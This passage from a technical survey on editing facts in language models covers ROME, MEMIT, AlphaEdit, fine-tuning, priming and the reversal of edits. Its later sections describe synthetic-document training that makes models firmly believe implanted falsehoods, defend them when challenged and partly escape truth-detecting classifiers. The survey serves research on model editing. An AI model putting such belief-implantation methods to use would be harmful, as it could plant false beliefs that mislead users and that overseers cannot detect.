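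Ma and colleagues built a benchmark, PEAK, to test editing methods on this measure. PEAK-CF has 1,962 invented additions across 32 relations. PEAK-T has 993 real facts from after 2021, which are closer to what an operator would want to insert. Each question has on average about ten correct answers and twenty wrong ones. The "hard" wrong answers are directly related to the new object, and the "random" ones are distant from it. Ma and colleagues filtered the answers so that every correct one was more probable than every wrong one before the edit.

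The table gives results in per cent for LLaMA-2 7B (2023) on PEAK-CF with hard wrong answers. The last two columns show results with APP added, a remedy that Ma and colleagues propose.

| Method | Edit success | Locality | Forgetting | Noise | Forgetting with APP | Noise with APP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 98 | 68 | 75 | 61 | 68 | 50 |
| MEND | 95 | 47 | 35 | 34 | 33 | 30 |
| MEMIT | 100 | 92 | 94 | 84 | 39 | 17 |
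| ROME | 100 | 94 | 93 | 82 | 43 | 20 |

ROME and MEMIT score best on edit success and locality but worst on forgetting and noise. MEND disturbs the neighbouring answers least, but its locality is poor. The damage was smaller but still large on the real facts in PEAK-T, with the older model GPT-J. ROME scored 60% on forgetting and 39% on noise, and MEMIT scored 50% and 36%.

APP adds three penalties to an editing method's training objective. They apply when a correct answer is not sufficiently more probable than a wrong one, when a correct answer loses probability, and when a wrong answer gains it. APP therefore needs a list of right and wrong answers for each edit. Ma and colleagues also trained the ordinary methods on the full list of correct answers. This cut ROME's forgetting score from 93% to 50%, but ROME's noise score fell only to 65%, compared with 20% under APP.

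Part of the forgetting score follows from arithmetic. In the Prince example, the new name takes 0.80 of the probability, so all the other names share at most 0.20, half of what the two real siblings had before. Even with a perfect ranking, the forgetting score would be at least 0.5, though the model might still list every sibling when asked for all of them. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that probabilities don't fully determine what a model writes. The changes in ranking are harder to excuse, because adding a sibling doesn't require a wrong name to overtake a real one.

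### Fine-tuning on unknown facts

Fine-tuning can insert many facts at once, but it may damage the model's existing knowledge. Gekhman and colleagues tested this with PaLM 2-S. They used their graded test of prior knowledge to sort questions into known and unknown, then built training sets of equal size with different proportions of unknown facts, drawn from 12 relations. The test questions covered facts outside the training sets, so the model could answer them only from what it had learned before fine-tuning.

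The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its test accuracy peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the training data, when it had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown. At that point, a model trained without the unknown examples did almost equally well. After 50 passes, the model had learned every example, and its test accuracy was lower the more unknown examples the training set contained.

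Gekhman and colleagues summarised the relationship in a formula:

Test accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

K and U are the known and unknown examples the model has learned, each as a share of the training set. If half the set is unknown, learning all of that half should lower accuracy by about 4.2 points, and measured accuracy fell from 43.0% to 38.8%. When the whole set was unknown, accuracy on facts that the original model had always answered correctly fell from 95.6% at the best stopping point to 55.8% at the end of training. Accuracy also fell on seven relations absent from the training data, but unknown examples lowered it less there, with U multiplied by 3.0 in the formula instead of 8.3.

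Stopping early or filtering out the unknown facts prevents this damage, but neither method adds the facts to the model. Anyone who wants the model to learn them needs to understand what causes the damage.

Gekhman and colleagues suggest that training on unknown facts teaches the model a habit of answering without support from its own knowledge. Kaplan and colleagues, who found a 15-point loss with newer models, attribute most of it to interference between similar names. Their experiment with random identifiers is strong evidence for interference, because the model learned all the facts about the identifiers and lost little of what it knew before, even though the habit should have formed in that case too. Habit may still have contributed slightly to the remaining losses of up to 4 points.

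Two further results suggest that the interference happens in the feed-forward layers. When Kaplan and colleagues trained only those layers, the model learned 94% of the unknown facts, and its accuracy on known facts outside the training set was 78%, about the same as when they trained the whole model. When they trained only the attention layers, it learned 1% of the unknown facts and kept 93% accuracy on the known ones. Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned their small models on new people and found that attention patterns stayed stable while accuracy on old facts fell. Most of the loss came in the first few hundred steps, before the model had learned much about the new people, so early stopping would not have helped. Mixing in old training data restored some of the lost facts but did not prevent the initial drop.

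Kaplan and colleagues reduced the loss from 15 points to about 2 with self-distillation. They first trained the model for one pass on known facts, so that it learned the question format, and saved a copy. They then trained it on the known and unknown facts together, with a penalty for moving its output probabilities away from the saved copy's. The model learned nearly as many new facts as under ordinary fine-tuning. Penalising changes in the weights instead worked less well, probably because a small change in the weights can still alter particular answers a great deal.

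### Spread to unrelated answers

A single new text can also change answers that have nothing to do with it. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, trained models on a text that associated joy with the colour vermilion. Afterwards, the models sometimes gave vermilion as the colour of sand, of polluted water and of human skin. Sun and colleagues call this effect priming and measure it as follows:

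Priming score = average over unrelated prompts of (probability of the keyword after training ÷ probability before)

They repeated the experiment with 1,320 texts and 12 keywords, training a model on each text separately. The best predictor of priming, the spread of a keyword to other prompts, was the keyword's probability in its own text before training. Keywords with a probability below about 0.001 spread, while more probable ones spread very little. The pattern held for PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models, and three exposures to a text were enough to produce it. Keywords spread mostly to prompts on the same theme. For example, a colour appeared much more often in answers about other colours than in answers about countries. Facts the model lacks often contain a surprising word, so inserting them is especially likely to cause priming.

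Sun and colleagues tested two ways to reduce priming. The first rewrites the text so that intermediate phrases lead up to the surprising word, which cut the median priming score by 75% in PaLM 2 and by 50% in the other models. The second discards the largest 8% of the weight updates, which cut priming in PaLM 2 by 96%. In both cases the models still learned the original text. They could not explain why priming occurs. It rose together with memorisation during training in PaLM 2, but not in Gemma or Llama.

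### Prompting, retrieval or new weights

An operator can supply a fact that postdates training in the prompt, usually by retrieving it from a store of documents, and leave the weights unchanged. Wu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *AKEW*, compared this approach with editing the weights, using real changes recorded in Wikidata after April 2021, such as new heads of government. For a model that held the previous answer, many of these changes are modifications, so the comparison is only an approximate guide to insertion.

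When facts were written as single triples, ROME, MEMIT and the prompting method IKE all scored 98% or more on GPT-J. On the newer Mistral 7B, ROME scored 24% and MEMIT 56%, while IKE scored at least 99%. The gap was wider when the source was a Wikipedia passage. Fine-tuning Mistral with LoRA on such passages gave almost no correct answers. IKE scored 92% when its memory held only the relevant passage, and 73% when it had to find that passage among all the others. Retrieval is therefore the weak point of prompting, and it gets harder as the memory grows.

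Prompting also seems to support reasoning better. *The Future of Facts* (2026) summarises earlier findings that models generalise much worse from fine-tuning than from text in the prompt, for instance when a question reverses a statement they have learned. Sun and colleagues found that the link between how surprising a keyword is and how much priming it causes was much weaker when the text was in the prompt.

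Removing the added text is less of a problem for insertion than for modification, because the model goes back to lacking the fact instead of returning to an old answer. Changing the weights still makes sense if the model has to work without a document store, or if users will need the fact in situations where a search would not find it. In those cases, recent evidence supports training on varied statements of the fact and self-distillation more than plain fine-tuning on one sentence.

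Inserting many facts in sequence remains difficult even with varied examples. O'Neill and colleagues taught Qwen3-4B twenty invented facts one after another, then tested it on the first nineteen. It answered 1% of the questions correctly when they trained each fact by repeating a single statement, and 46% when they used varied examples. In a further experiment, accuracy on an earlier fact depended on how they trained the later facts, and hardly at all on how they trained the fact itself. Repetition also changed the weights more, which may explain part of the difference.

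When the model could no longer answer any question about a fact, it still typically kept 69% of the gain in probability that training had given to the original statement. About two-thirds of its wrong answers contained material from facts it had learned later.

The twenty insertions also made prompting less effective. When the prompt supplied a different set of invented facts, the model answered 83.3% of application and reasoning questions correctly before the insertions and 73.9% after twenty insertions with varied examples. Its average score on a small set of mathematics, general knowledge and formatting questions also fell, from 81.0% to 62.3%. An operator who inserts some facts into the weights and supplies others in the prompt should therefore test both kinds of fact after each round of training.

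## Replacing a fact the model holds

A modification has to override an answer that the model already gives reliably. When Messi moves from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami, the new club must become more probable than the old one however the question is worded. Facts that follow from the transfer, such as his league, must change as well. The model should still be able to state that Messi played for Paris Saint-Germain until 2023.

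*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022), which introduced MEMIT, adds fluency to the usual requirements of edit success and locality. A model edited to hold that the basketball player Michael Jordan plays baseball should still write normal sentences instead of repeating the word "baseball".

Benchmarks often use a lenient test of whether the new object has replaced the old one. On CounterFact, an edit succeeds if the model gives the new object a higher probability than the old one, even when a third answer is more probable than both.

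### Errors, changes in the world and test falsehoods

How an edit should treat the old object depends on why it is being replaced. If a model names Frankfurt as the capital of Germany, the old answer was never true, and the edit should remove it completely. If the edited model then says that Frankfurt was the capital until recently, the edit has introduced a new error. When a fact is replaced because the world changed, the old object is still true of its period, and so are the facts that followed from it. For example, Messi's league in 2022 is still Ligue 1, even though he moved to Inter Miami in 2023.

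Falsehoods that researchers insert for testing raise a different problem, because no real-world facts determine what else should change with them. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that learns that gravity weakens with the cube of distance. It is unclear whether the length of the Earth's year should then change or some mechanism should keep it the same. Before training a model on a false fact, they therefore write several paragraphs about a world in which the fact is true.

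Tests that use falsehoods may also make modification look harder than it is for ordinary updates. Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues (2026), in *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories*, fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on direct questions about new facts, then asked it questions that depend on those facts. The model answered 86.5% of these correctly when the facts were plausible changes, such as a company's new chief executive with an invented name, and 23.7% when they were falsehoods from MQuAKE. Some of the questions about falsehoods combined up to four edits, which probably explains part of the gap.

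### Keeping the old value as history

A model can hold both the old object and the new one if each is dated. WikiUpdate, the dataset of real changes that Wu and colleagues built from Wikidata, stores a start date and an end date with each object. Its entry for the British head of government lists Boris Johnson from 24 July 2019 to 6 September 2022, and Rishi Sunak from 25 October 2022 with no end date. It omits Liz Truss, who held the office between them, because the dataset keeps only the latest holder and the last one to take office before April 2021.

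The dates are used to detect the change, but the entry's question is only who the head of government is. A model could pass this test and still place Sunak in office in 2020. A fuller test would also include the question of who led the government in 2020 and require the same answer before and after the edit.

Edit requests usually don't record when a fact was true. MEMIT excludes any batch that contains two requests with the same subject and relation but different objects, so an editor cannot ask it to store both Johnson and Sunak as head of government. The editor would have to write the period into the relation, as in (United Kingdom, head of government in 2020, Boris Johnson). The editor could then record a change of office-holder by inserting the new fact and adding an end date to the old one, without erasing any true statement. Gao and colleagues list a "temporally grounded world model"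 among the things that continual updating still requires.

### ROME step by step

ROME (Meng et al., 2022) changes one feed-forward weight matrix, W, so that the subject's key retrieves a new value. The method has three steps.

**The key, k\*.** The editor passes the subject's name through the model after 50 short random prefixes, each two to ten tokens long. At the last token of the name, the editor records the input to W and averages it over the prefixes:

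k\* = average over prefixes xⱼ of k(xⱼ + s)

The averaging makes the key less dependent on the words that happen to come before the name.

**The value, v\*.** The editor then searches for a vector that, substituted for the layer's output at that token, makes the model complete a prompt such as "Lionel Messi plays for" with "Inter Miami". The search minimises the sum of two quantities:

- the average over prefixes of −log P(o\* | xⱼ + p), which is small when the new object o\* is probable after the prompt p;
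- the divergence between the model's predictions for "Lionel Messi is a" with and without the substituted vector.

The divergence term discourages a vector that would turn Messi into something other than a footballer. This step changes no weights.

**The insertion.** The editor calculates the new matrix directly:

Ŵ = W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

C is KKᵀ, where the columns of K are keys that the layer receives when it processes ordinary text. Meng and colleagues estimate C from Wikipedia. If C is the identity matrix, the formula reduces to the simplified one from the discussion of insertion. Both formulas make the layer turn k\* into exactly v\*. Among all the matrices that do this, the full formula gives the one that changes the outputs for existing keys the least. The added matrix is a column multiplied by a row, so it has rank one, hence the name Rank-One Model Editing.

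A layer with two dimensions shows both the edit and its side effect. Let W and C be 2×2 identity matrices, k\* = (1, 0) and v\* = (0, 1). Then:

- v\* − Wk\* = (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1)
- C⁻¹k\* = (1, 0), and the denominator is 1
- the added matrix has rows (−1, 0) and (1, 0)
- Ŵ has rows (0, 0) and (1, 1)

The edited layer now turns the key (1, 0) into (0, 1), as required. If (1, 0) is the key for Messi and (0.6, 0.8) is the key for Mbappé, the edit also changes Mbappé's output. It adds (−1, 1) multiplied by 0.6, the overlap between the two keys. This moves Mbappé's output from (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 1.4), which is 60% as far as Messi's output moved. A subject with the key (0, 1) has no overlap with Messi's key and keeps its old output.

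The matrix C reduces an edit's effect on the outputs for common keys, but shifts part of that effect to keys the layer seldom receives. Suppose the layer receives keys like (0.6, 0.8) so often that C has rows (4.24, 4.32) and (4.32, 6.76). ROME then moves the output for (0.6, 0.8) only as far as about (0.51, 0.89). But the output for (0, 1), which the first edit did not change, becomes about (0.64, 0.36).

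ROME's choice of key also explains why it can disturb other facts about the same subject. The transformer processes text from left to right, so its state at the end of "Lionel Messi" is the same whether the sentence continues with "plays for" or "was born in". The edited layer returns nearly the same new vector in both cases, and later layers have to extract the right attribute from it. The search for v\* includes a term to preserve the model's continuation of "Lionel Messi is a", but no term to preserve his birthplace or former club.

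In 2022 tests, ROME outperformed its competitors on single edits. On GPT-J, it made the new object more probable than the old one for 99.9% of CounterFact prompts and 99.1% of rewordings. For neighbouring subjects, which share the old object and should keep it, that object remained more probable in 78.9% of cases, compared with 83.0% before the edit. Plain fine-tuning did almost as well on the first two measures but scored 10.3% on neighbouring subjects. Fifteen volunteers compared texts from models with 50 edited facts. They were 1.8 times more likely to choose ROME's text than that of constrained fine-tuning as consistent with the new fact, but they found it somewhat less fluent.

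The formula works on any matrix that maps keys to values, so it does not require a transformer. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applies it to Mamba, a language model with a different design.

### What MEMIT and AlphaEdit change

ROME matches its one new fact exactly, whereas MEMIT accepts small errors on both the new facts and the old ones. Its update to a layer is:

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

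The columns of K₁ are the new keys, and the columns of R are the differences between the desired outputs and the current ones. C₀ is the average of kkᵀ over ordinary text, multiplied by a constant λ, typically 15,000. A larger λ protects old facts more strongly but writes the new ones less fully.

MEMIT also spreads each edit over several layers, six in GPT-J. For each fact, it finds the internal state the model should have after the last of these layers. It then edits the layers in order, with each closing an equal share of the remaining gap. MEMIT recalculates the keys at every layer, because a change in one layer alters the inputs to the next.

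Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, restrict the update to directions that existing keys hardly use. They collect keys for 100,000 Wikidata-style triples drawn from Wikipedia in a matrix K₀ and find the directions in which K₀K₀ᵀ is close to zero. A projection matrix P keeps only those directions, so that PK₀ is approximately zero. The update is:

Δ = RK₁ᵀP(KₚKₚᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹

Kₚ holds the keys of earlier edits, and the identity matrix I comes from a penalty on large changes. Such an update leaves the layer's outputs for the sampled keys almost unchanged.

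The two-dimensional example shows how the methods differ. For MEMIT, C₀ is the identity matrix, and the table shows a single layer. For AlphaEdit, the only protected key is (0.6, 0.8), and the calculation omits the penalty.

| Key | Output before | ROME | MEMIT | AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited subject | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 1) |
| (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.4) | (0.3, 1.1) | (0.6, 0.8) |
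| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.75, 0.25) |

MEMIT stops halfway to the new value and causes half as much disturbance as ROME. AlphaEdit writes the new value in full without disturbing the protected key, but it does disturb the key outside the protected set. A real layer has thousands of dimensions, so it has more room for edits, but that room is still limited.

MEMIT's gains were largest for edits made in one batch. After MEMIT made 10,000 edits to GPT-J with facts from zsRE, the model answered 96.7% of the edited questions correctly, compared with 21.0% when ROME was applied one fact at a time. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that when edits were made in sequence, both methods increasingly disturbed other facts as the edits accumulated, although MEMIT was less prone to sudden collapse than ROME.

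AlphaEdit handles sequential edits much better than MEMIT and ROME. After 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B, the model gave the new object a higher probability than the old one in 98.9% of cases, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT and 64.4% for ROME. Guessing would score 50%. But AlphaEdit's score on neighbouring subjects fell from 89.5% to 67.9%. Its mathematical guarantee covers only the sampled keys in the edited layers, so it does not protect every related answer.

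Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, reproduced these scores at 2,000 edits, then continued editing. At 5,000 edits, all four models they tested scored 48% to 49% on edited facts, about the level of guessing. GPT-J recovered to 97.8% at 10,000 edits, which they could not explain. AlphaEdit worked on Qwen2.5 but failed on Phi-3 and Gemma-2, whose feed-forward layers differ from those the method assumes. The edited models produced incoherent text even where their probability scores were high. Suresh and Hariharan could not determine whether the edits or the published code caused this.

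### The consequences of one edit

As the example of Messi's league showed, the rule "change this fact and nothing else" cannot be followed literally. A single modification can require all three operations. One test edit by Cohen and colleagues replaces Bill Gates's spouse, Melinda Gates, with the Renaissance noblewoman Ricciarda Cybo Malaspina. For the model's answers to be consistent, Malaspina must gain Bill Gates as a husband, which is an insertion if the model holds nothing about her marriage. Bill Gates's mother-in-law must change, which is a modification. The model must also stop naming Bill Gates as Melinda Gates's husband, which is an erasure because the edit supplies no one to replace him.

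Cohen and colleagues call such implied changes ripple effects. They write R(δ) for the set of facts that a model must insert, modify or delete as a result of an edit δ. A workable rule would require everything outside the edited fact and R(δ) to stay the same, but no one can list R(δ) in full.

Their benchmark, RippleEdits, samples this set with hand-written rules for 54 relations and tests facts up to two steps from the edited subject or object. It has six criteria, shown here for the edit that gives Prince an invented sibling:

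| Criterion | What it tests | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Facts that follow by logic | Carminowe's sibling is Prince |
| Compositionality I | The edit combined with a fact about the new object | The professions of Prince's siblings include Carminowe's |
| Compositionality II | The edit reached from a different subject | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records include Carminowe |
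| Subject aliasing | The same fact under another name | Prince Roger Nelson has the new sibling |
| Preservation | Other true objects of the relation | Tyka Nelson is still a sibling |
| Relation specificity | Unaffected facts about the subject | Prince's mother stays the same |

None of the six asks for the former value of a fact that has changed over time.

The benchmark contains 4,000 edits. The 2,000 *recent* edits are real facts from Wikidata that changed after July 2022, and many are insertions for older models. The 1,000 *random* edits cover subjects at all levels of popularity. The 1,000 *popular* edits concern subjects whose Wikipedia pages were among the 1,000 most viewed in at least one month between 2020 and 2022. Random and popular edits replace the true object with a false one of the same type, such as Paris with London as the capital of France. The popular set is the best test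 of modification, because models usually hold the original facts.

Cohen and colleagues filtered the questions by what the model held beforehand and scored only edits that had succeeded. The table gives the percentage accuracy of MEMIT on GPT-2 XL and of GPT-3 with the new fact in the prompt.

| Criterion | MEMIT, recent | MEMIT, random | MEMIT, popular | Prompt, recent | Prompt, random | Prompt, popular |
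|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | 22 | 58 | 7 | 33 | 69 | 31 |
| Compositionality I | 30 | 31 | 45 | 100 | 83 | 86 |
| Compositionality II | 46 | 50 | 21 | 91 | 90 | 66 |
| Subject aliasing | 93 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Preservation | 100 | 20 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Relation specificity | 57 | 36 | 24 | 73 | 100 | 84 |
| Average | 58 | 49 | 50 | 83 | 90 | 78 |

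The two halves of the table also differ in model size, so comparing them overstates the advantage of prompting. On the same model, LLaMA 7B, prompting still beat ROME by 29 points on average. The preservation scores are weak evidence, because there is about one preservation question for every two edits, and an answer counts as correct if it names any one of the original objects.

Logical consequences were hardest for popular subjects, which Cohen and colleagues suggest is because an edit to a famous subject affects more linked facts. They also examined 200 wrong answers from LLaMA after ROME edits. The model gave the old answer in only 20.5% of them. It declined to answer in 45%, and named a wrong object or wrote unrelated text in 34.5%.

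Newer work has narrowed the gap but not closed it. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured five editing methods on GPT-J. On average, the methods correctly changed 63% of the related facts that should have changed, but they also changed from right to wrong 65% of the facts that should have stayed the same. This damage was more common when a fact's key was close to the edited fact's key, as the two-dimensional example would predict.

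Huang and colleagues' method, JNO, plans new values for the edited fact and its related facts together. It limits changes to keys that lie close to protected ones, and abandons an edit if the planned values do not produce the intended objects. On 839 popular edits to Llama 3 8B, JNO scored 72.1% on logical generalization and 72.4% on relation specificity, against 60.5% and 55.7% for AlphaEdit. JNO's edit success was lower, at 96.2% against 99.2%, partly because it abandoned some edits. Every method received the same list of related facts to change, so the older methods did not score low simply because they lacked that information.

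### Training on stories and synthetic documents

Weight edits have a further weakness in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. Gao and colleagues edited Qwen3-32B with plausible changes and tested it with and without these steps. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Reworded question, no steps | Reworded question, with steps | Dependent question, no steps | Dependent question, with steps |
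|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 37.7 | 6.2 | 3.0 | 0.9 |
| MEMIT | 61.7 | 7.0 | 3.6 | 1.4 |
| AlphaEdit | 63.2 | 13.5 | 4.3 | 3.6 |
| Fine-tuning on direct questions | 100 | 97.7 | 86.5 | 83.5 |
| Training on stories | 99.4 | 97.1 | 93.8 | 94.4 |

Even on the original wording, AlphaEdit's accuracy fell from 96.5% to 17.5% when the model reasoned before answering. People now use many models this way, so an edit that succeeds on a short completion can fail in ordinary use.

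The story method starts with a short background story about the change, such as a new chief executive at McDonald's. The model then writes questions whose answers depend on both the new fact and something it already holds, such as the slogan of the company the new executive leads. A copy of the model with the story in its prompt answers these questions. Gao and colleagues train a second copy, usually without the story in its prompt, to match the first copy's output probabilities.

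Stories worked better than isolated statements. Given only an isolated statement, the model sometimes produced reasoning that identified a conflict with real-world knowledge and treated the fact as a temporary assumption. The second copy learned to do the same when trained on this reasoning.

The false facts used for testing remained harder to install. After training on final answers alone, the model correctly answered 89.0% of the MQuAKE questions that depended on those facts when it answered directly, but 43.6% when it reasoned step by step. In one case, it recalled the false marriage it had learned, labelled it "fictional" and returned to its earlier answer. Training on the full reasoning raised the step-by-step score to 83.0%.

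Synthetic-document training teaches a model the new fact through thousands of generated texts. Slocum and colleagues start from a description of a world in which the fact is true. A language model proposes types of document, such as news articles and textbooks, then writes and revises many documents of each type. The researchers add a tag to the start of each document, mix 40,000 of them with 40,000 ordinary web pages, and fine-tune the target model on the mixture. Without the tags and web pages, the model brought up the new fact in answers to unrelated questions.

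They compared this method with AlphaEdit and with prompting on Llama 3.3 70B, using 24 false facts. For AlphaEdit, they split each description into single-sentence edits. They call the quality they measured *belief depth*, and tested it in three ways:

- **Use in other tasks.** A model that has learned that cakes bake at 450°F should apply that temperature when it writes code for a smart oven or estimates a bakery's maintenance costs.
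- **Resistance to challenge.** The researchers told the model that its training had included something false, asked it to criticise a text containing the claim, or had another model argue against the claim for four turns.
- **Internal representation.** A simple classifier, trained to separate true from false statements by the model's internal states, judged the implanted claim.

AlphaEdit did poorly throughout, often installing one aspect of a fact without its consequences. Prompted models used the false fact in other tasks but often abandoned it when challenged. Models trained on synthetic documents usually used it in other tasks and kept to it when challenged, defending it in debate. Longer reasoning, up to about 1,200 tokens, made little difference in a test with Qwen3-32B. Another language model graded the answers, and Slocum and colleagues discarded ambiguous ones, so the results cover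 only the clear cases.

The method worked well for false but plausible events, such as a golfer rejecting a move to a new league in 2022, but was less reliable for claims that contradict basic science. A model trained on the inverse-cube law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, yet identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. A stricter classifier, which searched for any consistent difference between implanted falsehoods and true statements, detected most of the falsehoods. It missed all the invented events dated after the model's training and three of the five dated before it. These results are encouraging for corrections and real changes, which are usually plausible, but the experiments did not test whether the model retained the old value as a past fact.

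The method also takes more compute than a single matrix calculation. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes a variant that needs less compute than the full method. It trains a model on 200 to 500 documents per fact, with the fact stated in the prompt, so that the model learns to treat facts listed there as true. This worked better than prompting the original model. But when a user kept pushing back, the model gave up the facts more easily than models trained on 10,000 documents about a single fact.

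## Whether modification is erasure followed by insertion

Replacing a fact looks like erasing the old fact and then inserting the new one. If that were right, any method that could modify a fact would include a way to erase one, and modification would not need separate study.

Modification can be erasure followed by insertion in a database, where a program can update Messi's club by deleting the row for Paris Saint-Germain and inserting one for Inter Miami. Logicians have a similar rule for how a rational agent should change its beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) describes the standard theory, which represents beliefs as a set of sentences K that includes everything its members imply. Contraction, K ÷ p, removes sentences from K until it no longer implies p. Expansion, K + p, adds p and its consequences. Revision, K ∗ p, adds p and keeps the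 set consistent. The Levi identity, which goes back to the philosopher Isaac Levi's work in the 1970s, defines revision as K ∗ p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p. The agent first gives up the negation of p, then adds p. If p is "Messi plays for Inter Miami", its negation follows from the beliefs that he plays for Paris Saint-Germain and that a player has only one club, so the agent must give up one of these before adding p. *Dynamics of Belief* (2015), which also deals with database updates, proves that the identity holds for knowledge bases made of if-then rules.

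Modifying a fact in a language model amounts to erasing it and inserting a new one only if the edit removes the old fact and the two steps can be done separately without harm. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 show that the old fact often survives an edit, and there is some evidence that separate steps interfere with each other.

### Whether an edit removes the old fact

ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit all add a matrix to the existing weights to make the new object probable. No term in their formulas removes the old object, which becomes less probable only because probabilities sum to 1. If a prompt makes the new object less probable, the model may output the old one.

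Hase and colleagues treated these aims as separate problems. One of their prompts was "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in", to which the true answer is Spain:

| Problem | Objective |
|---|---|
| Error injection | Make "Sweden" as probable as possible |
| Fact erasure | Make "Spain" as improbable as possible |
| Fact amplification | Make "Spain" as probable as possible |

Error injection is a modification with a false new object, while fact erasure does not specify which answer should replace "Spain". Two other problems involve a scrambled version of the subject.

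"Does Localization Inform Editing?" (Hase et al., 2023) tested whether edits work better in the layers where causal tracing locates the fact. It covered several editing problems, including fact erasure, and used ROME, MEMIT and two forms of constrained fine-tuning. On average, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result explained at most another 3.2%. If a modification had to begin by removing the stored fact, it should work best where the model stores that fact, but editing where tracing located the fact made almost no difference. The same was true of fact erasure.

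Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit overrides a fact stored elsewhere. Each layer of a transformer reads a running internal state and adds to it, so the model builds up its answer gradually. A strong signal for "Sweden" from one edited layer could outweigh the signal for "Spain" from several other layers, whether they come before or after it. This would explain why ROME scored above 96% in every GPT-J layer they tested except the last. The original fact would then still be in the weights.

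They offer this only as a hypothesis. Their tracing method may show where information about a fact passes through the network, which need not be where the weights store it. The experiments also used GPT-J and GPT-2 XL, which are now old and small.

### Bringing the old answer back

If an edit only overrides the old fact, cancelling the edit should restore the old answer without anyone teaching it to the model again. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* using only the edited weights, without the original weights or the edit request.

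Youssef and colleagues used singular value decomposition, which rewrites a matrix as a sum of simpler matrices ordered by size. ROME's update is one simple matrix, and it has to be large to make the new object dominant, so it should appear among the largest terms of the sum. They dropped the k largest terms, trying values of k up to 15 on 310 CounterFact edits, each made separately. The table shows the best result for each model.

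| Model | Terms dropped | Model gave its original output | Model still gave the new object |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 11 | 94.5% | 1.3% |
| GPT-J | 14 | 80.0% | 2.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 15 | 80.0% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 13 | 62.9% | 26.1% |

For example, one edit placed the headquarters of the Hellenic Army in Glasgow. After the reversal, GPT-2 XL again answered "Athens, Greece". The method failed to reverse an edit that made Nissan the creator of the BMW 5 Series, and Qwen2.5 still answered "Nissan".

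These percentages measure how often the first token of the answer matched the unedited model's first token, and the unedited model often wrote something other than the true fact. Given "Last Comic Standing was released on", GPT-2 XL originally continued with "DVD in the US on" rather than the name of a broadcaster. Rosati and colleagues found that GPT-J gave the old answer to only 8% of the CounterFact questions they sampled. The experiment therefore shows that the model's earlier behaviour usually returns, including the old fact where the model held one, as the override hypothesis would predict. It returns even though dropping the largest terms also discards part of the original matrix and so cannot restore that matrix exactly.

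Youssef and colleagues also showed that an edit changes the weights in a recognisable way. They trained other parts of the model to read the new object from the edited matrix, and this worked for 91% to 99% of ROME edits, depending on the model. Dropping the largest terms also changed the output more with edited weights than with unedited ones. As they varied k, GPT-J gave an average of 2.46 different continuations of the same text with edited weights and 1.37 with the original weights.

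Real models may contain many edits, some of which should stay. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, made 100 edits to a model and then tried to reverse 50 of them. They assumed that the editor knows which subjects and relations to reverse but has no copy of the original model. Their method trains multipliers between 0 and 1 that shrink individual entries within the largest terms. The multipliers are trained to match the output of a model with those terms removed entirely. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B on reworded questions.

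| Method and dataset | Matched the original model before reversal | Matched the original model after reversal | Other 50 edits kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, CounterFact | 28% | 76% | 84% |
| MEMIT, CounterFact | 21% | 59% | 55% |
| AlphaEdit, CounterFact | 26% | 50% | 57% |
| ROME, zsRE | 3% | 73% | 87% |
| MEMIT, zsRE | 3% | 47% | 49% |
| AlphaEdit, zsRE | 5% | 41% | 49% |

ROME edits, which change one layer, were easier to reverse than MEMIT and AlphaEdit edits. Jiang and colleagues attribute the difference to MEMIT and AlphaEdit spreading each edit over several layers. The lower figures for these two methods do not show that they remove more of the old fact, because the training target only roughly approximated the original model. On CounterFact, the target matched that model for only 61% of the MEMIT edits and 51% of the AlphaEdit edits, so the selective method had little chance of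 doing better.

A user may be able to bring back an old answer without access to the weights. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, edited Llama 3 8B Instruct and then placed a short text containing the old object before each question. In their main example, the edit changes the US president from Joe Biden to Donald Trump, and the added text is a question about whether Biden is the president. Without the added text, each method in the table scored 100% on the edited questions. The table shows how often the old answer returned when the text was added.

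| Method | Wikipedia summary of the old object | Old object repeated | Question stating the old fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 49% | 31% | 29% |
| ROME | 55% | 62% | 38% |
| MEMIT | 53% | 40% | 37% |
| AlphaEdit | 73% | 68% | 35% |

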